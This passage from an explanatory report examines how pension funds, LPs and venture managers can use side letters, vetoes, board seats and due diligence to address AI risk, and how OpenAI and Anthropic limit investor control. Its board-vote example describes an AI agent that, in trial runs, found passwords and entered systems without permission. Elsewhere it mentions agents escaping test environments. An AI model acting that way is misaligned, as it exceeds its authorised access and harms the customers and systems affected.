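An excuse right seldom reduces how much money an AI company receives. Suppose the $1 billion fund from the earlier example invests $40 million in an AI company. An excused LP with 5% of commitments avoids paying $2 million, but the manager can collect this from the other investors, whose payments rise by about 5%. Under the template, the manager can ask them for up to 50% more than their original share, so the company would still get its $40 million unless LPs with more than a third of the commitments were excused or the manager dropped the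 deal.

### Side letters and most-favoured-nation clauses

A *side letter* is a separate contract that gives one LP terms the LPA does not contain. In a primer for fund managers, the law firm Cooley recommends using side letters for one investor's particular needs and the LPA for restrictions on the whole fund. A side letter is therefore much more likely to give an LP extra information about AI companies than to ban the fund from buying them.

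Very little is known about AI clauses in side letters, because the letters are confidential and no clause on AI risk at portfolio companies appears to have become public. Cooley's list of common subjects in venture side letters includes sanctions, China and digital assets, but not AI. Some LPs may well have negotiated AI terms, but the surveys of LPs' concerns are not evidence that any have.

Many LPs also have a *most-favoured-nation* (MFN) clause, which lets them claim better terms the manager has given to others. European managers often grant this right to every LP in the main contract, while American LPs more often have to ask for it, according to Dechert's *Private Fund Side Letters* (2024). Under ILPA's template, the manager tells every LP what all the side letters contain, and each LP gets any better terms. The exceptions include excuse rights, seats on the advisory committee and rights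 that serve one LP's own legal position or internal policy.

In practice managers often limit MFN clauses by size. As Cooley explains, an LP may be able to claim only the terms of investors that committed the same amount or less. It often has 30 days to choose, and it should have to accept any obligations attached to the right. (A US court annulled new federal limits on preferential terms in 2024.)

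Because of the size limit, more LPs can claim a clause when a small LP wins it, but small LPs have the least bargaining power. If an LP with $25 million in the fund wins an AI clause, every LP with an MFN clause and at least that much in the fund can claim it, whereas only the very largest can claim one won by an LP with $200 million. Managers also know that a promise to one LP may become a promise to twenty. IQ-EQ and Kirkland & Ellis' *The Fund Manager's Guide to Side Letters* (2026) urges them to weigh the wider impact of each term, especially MFN clauses.

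### An example: notice of serious AI incidents

Suppose a pension fund that holds 5% of the $1 billion fund wants a side letter requiring the manager to tell it about serious AI incidents at portfolio companies. The two sides first have to define a serious incident, which might include a death or major damage caused by a company's AI system, the theft of a model, or an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. They also have to set a deadline, such as ten business days after the manager learns of the incident.

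The manager can't report these incidents if it doesn't know about them, so it needs matching promises from the companies. Each company's investment contract would have to require it to record incidents, report them promptly to the fund and let the fund pass the reports to its LPs. Without that permission, a confidentiality clause could prevent the manager from sharing what it knows. A partner in the firm who hears about an incident while sitting on the company's board has a similar problem, since directors generally have to keep the company's secrets. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may not hear about a fault in the model unless that developer reports it.

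The manager can ask for these promises whenever it makes a new investment. With companies it has already invested in, it would probably have to wait until they next needed money. A young start-up might agree readily, but a frontier developer in which the fund holds 0.01% would have little reason to. The manager is therefore likely to offer the pension fund something weaker, such as agreeing to make reasonable efforts to obtain the promises and to tell the pension fund whatever it may lawfully disclose. The pension fund could accept this if the manager also agrees to give it a yearly list of the companies that refused, so that it knows how much the clause covers.

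Other LPs may then claim the same clause. Sending them the same notice takes the manager little extra effort and strengthens its case when it asks companies to cooperate. Under ILPA's template, though, other LPs could not claim a right that served only the pension fund's own AI policy, so a pension fund that wants them to have the clause too should ask for it as a general right to information.

If a public records law might force a public pension fund to publish an incident report, the manager may withhold the report or let the fund read it but not keep a copy.

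If the manager rejects the clause, the pension fund must either drop it or not invest its $50 million. If the manager signs and then ignores the clause, the pension fund can sue, and a material breach of a side letter also counts as misconduct for which LPs can remove the manager. After receiving a notice, the pension fund can't make the AI company do anything, but it can question the manager and warn the other LPs, which the template's confidentiality terms allow.

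### The advisory committee and the control rule

The pension fund can also raise an incident with the advisory committee if it has a seat. Under ILPA's template, the manager appoints three to seven LP representatives, each with one vote however much their institution has invested. An LP that wants a seat can ask for one in its side letter. The committee votes on conflicts of interest, such as a plan for the fund to buy shares in an AI company from one of the manager's own partners, but not on ordinary investments.

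For AI risk, the committee is more useful for getting information. It can request information about the fund's investments, and the manager has to supply it. Any LP with a representative can call a meeting, and the members can meet without the manager. They can also hire professional advisers at the fund's expense, so a committee could in principle hire an AI safety expert to review the fund's largest AI holdings, though the manager could ignore the expert's advice.

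LPs sometimes hold back because an LP that helps control the fund's business can traditionally lose its limited liability. This risk is small in Delaware, whose law governs ILPA's template and many American funds. Under section 17-303 of the state's limited partnership act, an LP that helps control the business is liable only to people who did business with the fund and reasonably believed, based on the LP's conduct, that the LP was a general partner.

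The section also lists *safe harbours*, activities that don't count as control. They include advising the general partner, voting to remove it and serving on a committee. An LP in a Delaware fund can therefore ask hard questions about AI, and even urge the manager to avoid a company, with little legal risk. The LP should not negotiate with companies as if it ran the fund. Other places may have stricter rules, so an LP needs to check the law that governs its own fund.

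### Regular reports

Managers following ILPA's template report to LPs every quarter and send audited accounts once a year. They also provide information on each portfolio company and any reporting on ESG risks that an LP requests. An LP could ask every year which companies train their own models, which have published safety policies and which have had serious incidents. A manager that hasn't arranged to collect this information may not know the answers.

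LPs can make such requests easier to meet by agreeing on what to ask. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes how Invest Europe, a trade body for private equity, worked with VentureESG and seven of Europe's biggest state-backed LPs on a common ESG reporting template. Most European start-ups were expected to use it that year. LPs could add a few AI questions to a form like this, so that start-ups answer them once instead of separately for each investor.

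### Removing the manager

LPs can also act against the manager itself, but only if enough of them agree. The table gives the thresholds in ILPA's template, some of which are open to negotiation. It leaves out commitments by the manager's own people.

| Action | Share of commitments needed | Support that an LP with 5% needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Call an extra meeting of the partners | At least 20% | At least 15% |
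| Remove the manager for misconduct | More than 50% | More than 45% |
| Remove the manager without fault | More than 75% | More than 70% |
| End the period for new investments early | More than 75% | More than 70% |
| Change most terms of the LPA | More than 75%, plus the general partner's consent | More than 70% |
| Change the investment policy | More than 90% | More than 85% |

Misconduct by a manager includes gross negligence and a material breach of the limited partnership agreement, but an AI disaster at a portfolio company is not misconduct by itself. A manager that promised in its ESG policy to check the safety of AI companies and never did so might have committed misconduct, although under some contracts a court would have to confirm this first.

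A removed manager loses its fees. It also loses its share of future profits if it was removed for misconduct, but a manager removed without fault normally keeps at least part of its profit share on existing investments. LPs are very unlikely to remove a manager over AI risk alone, especially if its AI investments are doing well, and the fund would still own the same companies if they did.

### Joining the next fund

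A fund under ILPA's template lasts ten years, with two possible one-year extensions, but the manager wants to raise money for another fund well before then. It can start charging fees on a similar new fund when the five-year investment period ends, or earlier if it has invested 60% of the commitments in companies. Before committing to the new fund, an LP can compare what the manager promised about AI risk with what it did, and ask for better terms. The comparison comes too late to change the first fund's investments, but a manager that expects it has a reason to keep its promises.

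The more a manager needs an LP, the more the LP's threat to leave matters. Many managers do need their LPs. *Five critical side letter considerations for GPs* (Partington, 2026) cites an ILPA finding that more than half of LPs, and nearly 70% of large ones, had more bargaining power over side letters than a year earlier.

The most popular venture firms are in a much stronger position. Five firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed to US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, and the next ten raised 15.4%, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026) names the five as Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund, Kleiner Perkins and Battery Ventures. Firms like these can probably fill a fund without any particular pension plan's money. Pandian and Dunbar, who worked at PRI, heard in 2022 that some LPs were afraid to raise ESG issues in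 case the manager refused them a place in the fund. Their evidence was anecdotal, but the large gains on AI companies since then have given LPs even more reason to worry.

If a popular manager turns an LP away, the LP loses the returns, and its place may go to an investor that doesn't care about AI risk. Several large LPs asking for the same modest term would be harder to turn away, provided they were all prepared to leave. An LP acting alone will usually do better with a new manager that is struggling to raise its first fund. These managers also tend to back companies early, when it is easiest to gain influence.

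## What fund managers can ask of private AI companies

A fund manager, unlike its LPs, negotiates directly with the companies it backs and can ask them for three kinds of rights. A *right to know* gives the fund information. A *right to vote* gives it a say in a decision, though others can outvote it. A *right to veto* lets it block a decision even if everyone else supports it. Venture contracts use all three mainly to protect the fund's money, so a manager that cares about AI risk has to adapt them.

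In the earlier example, a fund pays $40 million for 10% of a company worth $400 million. Suppose the company is a start-up whose AI agent writes and runs code on its customers' computers. A faulty agent could delete a customer's files or leak its data, and criminals might use the agent to attack other companies.

### Due diligence

*Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes two stages in a fund's investigation of a start-up before it invests. The fund first conducts interviews, reads the founders' business plan and does some research of its own. If it is still interested, it and the company sign a *term sheet*, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the deal. Lawyers and other advisers then check the details, and the company puts its accounts, contracts and other records in an online data room and answers follow-up questions.

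Before it invests, a fund has no right to information from the company, but the company wants its money. The fund can therefore ask for the results of every safety test, a list of past incidents and permission for an outside expert to test the AI system by attacking it. If the system is an agent, the fund can ask which computer systems it can enter without a person's approval and how quickly the company can switch it off. The fund can also talk to former employees, who may know about tests that the company skipped. If the founders refuse to answer, the fund can decline to invest.

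Many investors start with different questions. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) suggests three for a fifteen-minute first call: whether the company can give a live demonstration with inputs the investor chooses, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and what its three biggest customers use the product for every day. Under the framework, investors then check whether the product really uses AI, since some start-ups have secretly relied on human workers. These questions are sensible, but a company could answer them all well and still sell a dangerous product.

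### The term sheet and vetoes

The fund should ask for any rights over AI risk before it signs the term sheet. McCarter & English's *Anatomy of a Term Sheet* (2020) explains that an investor wanting to change the terms later needs a reason, such as something it found in due diligence. Unlike a security breach that the founders had hidden, a general worry about AI would not be a good reason.

Protective provisions let investors veto some company decisions. According to *Management controls*, a guide by the British law firm Shoosmiths, a company typically needs its investors' consent for large changes, such as a sale of the company, a stock market listing or a change to its articles of association. It needs the consent of the director they appointed for business matters, such as spending above the budget or signing an onerous contract. American deals have a similar division. Nixon Peabody's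 *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement* lists large debts, strategic partnerships and a change in the company's main business among the decisions that may need approval from the preferred shareholders' directors.

None of these items would normally stop the start-up from releasing an unsafe agent. The fund could ask to add items that would, such as releasing a product that has failed an agreed safety test, or letting the agent control a new kind of equipment. The clause should name an event that both sides can recognise, because they can agree on whether the agent failed a test much more easily than on whether it is "unsafe".

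A veto only lets a fund block a company's actions, so a fund that wants yearly security tests needs the company to promise to carry them out. Vetoes also usually belong to a whole class of shares, so a fund that owns a fifth of the class may need other investors to join it. An investor can also use a veto to block safety measures. For example, an investor whose approval is needed for spending above the budget could refuse to approve a larger safety team.

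### Information rights

Once it has invested, the fund has a contractual right to certain information. According to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, this is mainly financial data and details of who owns the company. A sudden legal bill or the loss of a large customer might be a sign of an AI accident, but a near miss that cost nothing would not show up in the accounts.

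Most American deals start from the model contracts of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024) entitles "Major Investors" to financial statements. The parties negotiate the minimum shareholding needed to qualify, and the company can exclude an investor that its board reasonably considers a competitor. Major Investors can usually also inspect the company's records and make reasonable requests for other information, and a fund could use both rights to ask for safety test results.

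The October 2025 version states that the company has no duty to create new information, as Nixon Peabody points out. If the start-up never tested whether its agent could break into other systems, the fund has no results to request. A fund that wants to know about AI risk therefore needs the company to promise to run certain tests, record incidents and share the results.

Foreign investors may get fewer rights. To comply with US rules on foreign investment, NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) includes optional wording that denies an investor a board seat, an observer seat and important non-public technical information. A sovereign wealth fund that invests directly in an American AI company could therefore supply a great deal of money and still have no right to see how the company's models behave in tests.

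### Observers and directors

A board observer can learn about problems earlier than an investor who waits for reports, and can speak at meetings if the company allows it. But the company can usually send the observer out. Holloway's *Example Observer Agreement* allows this if the observer's presence could reveal trade secrets, create a conflict of interest or weaken the confidentiality of legal advice. Stradley Ronon's *Board Observers* recommends similar limits to companies, and the 2025 NVCA model widened the exceptions for conflicts and competitive harm.

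These exceptions could easily cover AI safety. A company may treat its test results as trade secrets, and after a serious accident the board will want to talk to its lawyers in private. An observer who wants to hear about these matters should ask for a clause guaranteeing at least a summary.

A director has a vote and normally sees everything the board sees. Investors generally get the right to appoint a director from the *voting agreement*, a contract in which the shareholders agree on who chooses each director (Gunderson Dettmer, *Venture Financing Process Part IV*, 2025). Antitrust law can restrict partners at the same investment firm from joining the boards of competing companies.

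Under US law, a director nominated by a fund must do what they believe is best for the company and all its stockholders, not just for the fund (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, *Venture Capital 2025*, 2025). The fund can tell its director what it thinks about AI risk, but it can't order the director to vote for the fund's benefit. For example, if the fund needs to sell its shares soon, a partner who sits on the company's board isn't allowed to push for an early launch just to raise the share price.

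Whether a veto belongs to the fund or to its director therefore matters. A fund voting as a shareholder can usually follow its own interests, including its LPs' wish to avoid AI disasters, but its director has to consider the company's interests even when using a right that the fund negotiated. Bennett and colleagues note that companies and investors may think carefully about which decisions to give to directors and which to stockholders.

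### A board votes on a delay

Suppose the start-up plans to launch its agent in March. Its seven-member board has three founders, two investor directors and two independent directors. In 3 of 200 trial runs, the agent found passwords on a test computer and used them to enter systems without permission. The investor directors want to delay the launch by three months while engineers fix this.

Managers usually decide when to launch a product, so the investor directors first have to get the question onto the board's agenda. If all seven directors vote, a delay needs four votes. The investor directors win four to three if both independents join them but lose if only one does, so it matters a great deal who chose the independents.

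The two investor directors also have to show that a delay is good for the company. Suppose the delay would cost $20 million in salaries and lost sales, and launching now brings a 10% chance of a break-in that would cost the company $300 million. The expected loss from launching is 10% of $300 million, or $30 million. If the engineers can remove the risk, the company's expected gain from waiting is $10 million.

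If the chance of a break-in is only 5%, the company's expected loss falls to $15 million, and a delay would leave it $5 million worse off. The same break-in might do $1 billion of damage to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for. At a 5% chance, the expected damage to them is $50 million, so society would gain a net $45 million from the delay. The directors of an ordinary US company normally can't choose to lose money just to spare outsiders.

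In practice nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 10%, so the directors have room for judgement. Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information unless someone shows otherwise. Directors can also consider the customers and reputation that the company would lose after a break-in. Those who honestly think the launch is too risky for the company can therefore vote to delay it with little fear of a lawsuit, and those who honestly disagree can vote to go ahead with the same protection.

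What the fund could do about the launch depends on the rights it negotiated:

| What the fund has | What it can do about the launch |
|---|---|
| Information rights | Ask for the test results, if they exist |
| Board observer | Hear the discussion and perhaps argue for a delay, unless the company excludes the observer |
| One director | Argue for a delay and cast one vote in seven, in the company's interest |
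| Director's veto over products that fail a safety test | Block the launch through its director, if the director thinks this is best for the company |
| Shareholder veto over the same products | Block the launch for its own reasons, if enough of the share class agrees |

If the investor directors lose the vote, they can propose a smaller step, such as releasing the agent to ten customers who agree to keep it away from sensitive systems. They can also ask for their objections to be recorded in the minutes, which may worry colleagues who would have to explain the decision after an accident. Resigning in protest sends a stronger message, but a director who resigns can't vote on the next launch.

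### Later funding and exit

Most start-ups need more money within a year or two, and the fund can then ask for things it failed to get the first time. Large investors usually have the right, but not the duty, to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage stake. If the fund refuses to invest again, other investors may suspect that it knows of a problem. A refusal can hurt an AI company badly because, as PitchBook-NVCA observe, the speed of AI development gives an advantage to companies with plenty of cash.

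The fund can also pay in instalments, known as *tranches*, that depend on milestones. The NVCA model contracts have included terms for this since October 2025. Our start-up might get $25 million up front and another $15 million when an outside tester confirms that the agent no longer uses passwords it finds. Unlike a right to information, this gives the founders a financial reason to fix the problem before the first $25 million runs out.

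The contract has to say who decides whether the company has reached the milestone. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* warns that disputes are likely if it doesn't. An optional clause in the NVCA model documents converts an investor's preferred shares into common shares if the investor fails to pay a tranche it owes, which removes the protective rights that came with the shares it already has. Under that clause, a fund that withheld money over a new AI concern after the company had met the agreed milestone could lose its vetoes.

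Most of the fund's contractual rights end when the company lists, is sold or closes down. Before a sale, a veto lets investors reject a buyer they expect to be careless with the technology. But the same contracts can help investors hurry a company into listing, since *demand registration rights* let them require it to file for a public offering. Many companies have put off listing in recent years, so their investors have kept these rights for longer. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) attributes the delays partly to the private money still available to these companies.

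### Pledges and tools for AI risk

Venture firms have tried to agree on what to ask. In October 2023 Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst, announced a plan by Responsible Innovation Labs, a group of investors and technology executives he had helped found. Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) reported that investors who signed up would agree to disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. The US Commerce Department gave feedback on the plan, and the group released the final version in November.

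The final version asks start-ups and their investors to secure internal support for responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products, and keep improving them. Responsible Innovation Labs had promised an "accountability mechanism" in its *Overview*, but the commitments are voluntary. Thirty-five investors signed at the start, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). By early 2024 more than 100 venture funds and others in the industry had signed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*.

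Nobody appears to have published evidence that the pledge changed or stopped an investment. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* reported that the pledge was partly meant to head off government regulation that some investors feared would reduce their returns. Other investors disliked even a voluntary pledge, and Axios reported that Marc Andreessen responded with "Absolutely not". In 2024 many venture investors campaigned against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed that year. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as one of the bill's most forceful opponents.

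Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that invests only in AI and signed the pledge, published a more practical tool based on its own due diligence. Morris and Rosenberg's *Underwriting Responsible AI* describes the firm's Responsible AI for Startups framework as a *risk register*, a list of things that could go wrong. It covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance and technical risk. The investor scores each risk by its likelihood and the harm it would do, and the framework suggests ways to reduce it. Radical wants the scores to guide an investment committee's discussion without dictating the outcome.

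Risk scores that multiply likelihood by harm can hide catastrophic risks. If each is rated from 1 to 5, a frequent but trivial billing error scores 5 × 1 = 5. A very unlikely attack on a power grid also scores 1 × 5 = 5, although it could do millions of times more damage. An investor worried about extreme harm should look at the most harmful risks separately, whatever their score.

Radical invited other investors to share cases with confidential details removed and planned to publish fictionalised examples with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, according to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors*. The firm says it uses the underlying material in its own decisions. It is unclear how many others have used it.

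In December 2025 ReframeVenture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute released a due diligence tool for venture funds. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the tool's questions vary with the company's industry and stage. Fund managers can use them to look for blind spots, weak governance, hidden technical problems and dependence on another company's model. The questions also cover how the start-up's data and choice of suppliers affect its reliability, legal compliance and users' trust.

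In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Project Liberty Institute's Paul Fehlinger gives examples of decisions such questions are meant to inform, such as whether to back a digital health company that can't say where its training data came from, or an education company whose AI tutors behave unpredictably. The tool seems best suited to start-ups that build products on AI. A fund considering a developer of very powerful models would need to add questions about dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

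In *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up*, Reframe Venture (2025) tells investors to use the tool to work out what matters and what to investigate further, rather than send it to founders as a form. This should save start-ups some paperwork, though it makes different funds' findings harder to compare. Reframe's research lead, Oliver Nixon, wrote in ImpactAlpha that the tool was seeing "fast-growing interest" from venture firms, but he did not say how many used it or what they decided as a result.

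### What venture firms do

In 2023 Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre studied two *accelerators*, which fund and train very young companies, and the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI. The two groups read the firms' public policies and sent each firm detailed questions in May. In November they wrote again with their findings and asked for comments. None of the twelve firms replied to either letter.

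Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) reports that three of the twelve firms publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invested. Only one said it carried out due diligence on human rights, and only one already helped its portfolio companies with responsible technology. The study measured what firms published, so some may have asked founders about these risks without saying so publicly. It also predates all the tools described above except an early draft of the pledge, so its figures are out of date.

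Fehlinger reports that 73% of the 56 venture investors in the 2026 survey mentioned earlier thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among those with more than five years' experience, 83% thought so. According to ImpactAlpha, 84% of those surveyed were concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it, and 91% saw a significant opportunity in companies that sell tools for AI safety and oversight. The study also included interviews with 30 venture investors and LPs.

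The organisations behind the survey promote responsible AI investing and recruited respondents largely from their own communities. In December 2025 Reframe Venture said it had 50 responses and wanted 100, but it ended up with 56. Investors with little interest in the subject probably didn't fill in the ten-minute form. Even in a random sample of 56, a result of 73% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

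This bias probably inflates the figures for interest and belief. It also makes the low figures more informative, including the finding that fewer than half of those surveyed included responsible AI in their due diligence. If investors who belong to responsible investment networks seldom check for AI risk, other venture firms are unlikely to do so more often.

### Can due diligence govern AI?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that due diligence can do some of the work of regulation, together with insurance, audits and customers' purchasing standards. Investors look for AI risks before they decide where to put their money. A company that manages its risks well gets money more easily, so its competitors have a reason to improve too. The paper values an investment as

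RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value and E(X) is the expected return. The standard deviation σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a careful company has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $80 million, while a reckless one has an expected return of $120 million and a standard deviation of $200 million. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the careful company at $60 million and the reckless one at $20 million. An investor with a λ of 0.1 values them at $92 million and $100 million, and so prefers the reckless company.

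Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, and that the formula leaves out harm to others unless the investor adds it. Venture funds also have a lasting reason to tolerate variation in returns. According to Aran and Packin, about 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns. A fund can lose everything on most of its companies and still do very well if one becomes enormous, so it has little reason to pay extra for a safe company.

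The evidence in *AI Governance through Markets* comes from shareholders in a listed company rather than venture funds. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal payments, investors pressed the company to disclose more about its risks and, according to the paper, helped to change its strategy. Those investors were responding to a disaster, but the argument for due diligence depends on venture funds noticing a danger before they invest.

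It is unclear how closely venture funds examine companies before investing. A survey of nearly 900 venture investors found that they spent an average of 118 hours on each investment, took 83 days to complete it and called ten references. Aran and Packin think these figures no longer describe the industry. Investors have reduced or dropped reference calls and often skip background checks. Tiger Global, a hedge fund that became a major venture investor, sometimes finished its due diligence in a few days. The share of deals with a formal opinion from lawyers also fell from about three-quarters to about half within three years.

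Competition for the best companies explains much of this. Founders with several offers can choose the investor who decides quickly and asks the fewest awkward questions. Each fund therefore hopes that another has checked the company, and treats a famous investor's presence as proof that the company is sound. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence", and if every fund relies on it, the company may go unchecked.

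Their main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised more than $2 billion from well-known investors before it collapsed in 2022. Sequoia Capital invested $214 million without discovering the improper ties between FTX and a trading firm that its founder also owned. Tiger Global invested $38 million after hiring the consultancy Bain & Company to examine FTX. Limited partners can rarely sue over such mistakes, since fund contracts usually protect managers who acted in good faith.

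Much of this evidence concerns fraud during the investment boom around 2021, so it doesn't show directly how funds examine AI risk. They probably examine it less than fraud, because fraud can destroy the fund's own investment, while some AI harm falls entirely on other people and a harmful company may be very profitable. AI risk is also harder to check. A fund can check a bank balance in an afternoon, but few venture firms employ anyone who could judge whether a model would help to design a weapon.

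Due diligence may still catch AI problems that threaten sales. A hospital won't buy software that leaks patients' records, so a fund has good reason to ask about leaks. Tomei and colleagues recommend standard disclosures, which would help with other risks too. If every AI company had to publish the same safety information, no fund would lose a deal by asking for it. Aran and Packin suggest a voluntary industry code and non-binding guidance from the US securities regulator, because they fear that strict rules would drive start-ups towards other sources of money.

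### Small stakes, pooled vehicles and founder control

Investment in AI has become concentrated in a few companies that have little need for any particular fund's money. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) found that 0.05% of US venture deals accounted for half of the money invested in 2025. A fund with a tiny share of such a deal may fall below the threshold for information rights and will almost certainly have no seat on the company's board.

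Some investors don't appear on the company's list of shareholders because they invest through a *special-purpose vehicle* (SPV), an entity that pools money to buy shares in one company. The SPV's manager deals with the company, and the investors have a contract only with the SPV. They can ask the manager about AI risk, but the manager may have no information rights to pass on, especially if the SPV bought its shares from an employee or another investor.

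Due diligence can be weak in such vehicles too. Before Uber's 2019 listing, Morgan Stanley offered its wealthiest clients a $475 million special fund that held Uber shares. Aran and Packin report that the bank admitted to "limited due diligence" and had not independently verified the information it received. An asset owner that wants influence over an AI company should therefore find out whether it is buying shares directly or through an SPV, and who will vote the shares.

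Founders can also keep control by holding shares with extra votes or the right to choose most of the board. If the founders of the coding start-up had four of the seven seats, the two investor directors would lose four to three even if the only independent director voted with them. Venture firms often accept this because founders like it. Founders Fund, an early investor in SpaceX, advertises that it has never removed a founder. Several venture funds together may own most of a company's shares, as Axios notes, but they can overrule its founders only if those shares carry enough votes and the funds agree.

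## How frontier AI developers limit investors' control

Some start-up founders keep control by holding shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by each letting a body that ordinary investors don't elect choose most or all of the company's directors. They designed these structures partly to protect decisions about AI safety from investors who want quicker profits, but the structures also shut out investors who want more caution.

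### Why developers distrust investor control

Shareholders profit from a risky product but bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, as the example of a $5 trillion accident showed. If they elect the directors, a director who delays a dangerous but profitable model may lose the next election. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company warned investors in a draft of its listing documents that some decisions might go against their financial interests, even over the long term.

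The argument for limiting investors' control applies best to concentrated investors such as venture funds. A universal owner might want more precautions than the founders do, but a company whose shares trade freely can't give votes only to cautious buyers.

### Public benefit corporations

Both companies use the *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

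If the coding start-up in the earlier example had been a PBC, its directors could have delayed the launch at the company's expense just to protect outsiders.

They don't have to, however. A court will generally accept how directors balance profit against other people's interests if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only stockholders can sue over that balance, although other people can still sue over an injury. In a listed PBC, the stockholders who sue need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which is easy for a large pension fund. PBC status therefore gives directors a lot of freedom, and how they use it depends mostly on who appoints them.

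### OpenAI in November 2023

Until 2025 a non-profit board governed OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that took investors' money. Investors could not elect or remove board members, and OpenAI had warned them that its mission came before profit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes to an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

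Some of what investors did is public. On 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Microsoft could make these offers without a vote because it had the money and computers to support a new team.

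It is less clear how much the investors mattered. The employees might have forced the reversal on their own, and they had money at stake too, since many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute, though an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that investors would overrule a board that tried to stop a dangerous model. It is better evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may achieve little if the staff and the main supplier of money and computing side with the chief executive.

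### OpenAI since the restructuring

Investors later used their money to change OpenAI's structure. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a PBC. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26% stake and Microsoft got about 27%.

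State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Stokel-Walker reports that under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The other shareholders, who own 74% of the company, can't elect any directors.

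Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general also required the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, whereas PBC law would let them weigh it against shareholders' financial interests.

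Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a risky model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. No case of the committee halting a release appears to have become public. Perhaps no model has needed it, or perhaps the committee has been too reluctant to step in. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about their governance.

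Aprill thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Aprill doubts they can ignore the potential profits. The foundation itself has a large financial interest. If it still held 26% at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking by December 2026, its stake would be worth about $325 billion.

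Two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the commercial board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who in September 2026 joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer of the commercial board. He can therefore hear the commercial directors' discussions and then vote at the foundation, which can replace them.

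### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

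By October 2026 the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the board worked just before the listing. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders (the private investors) elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust filled the other four seats.

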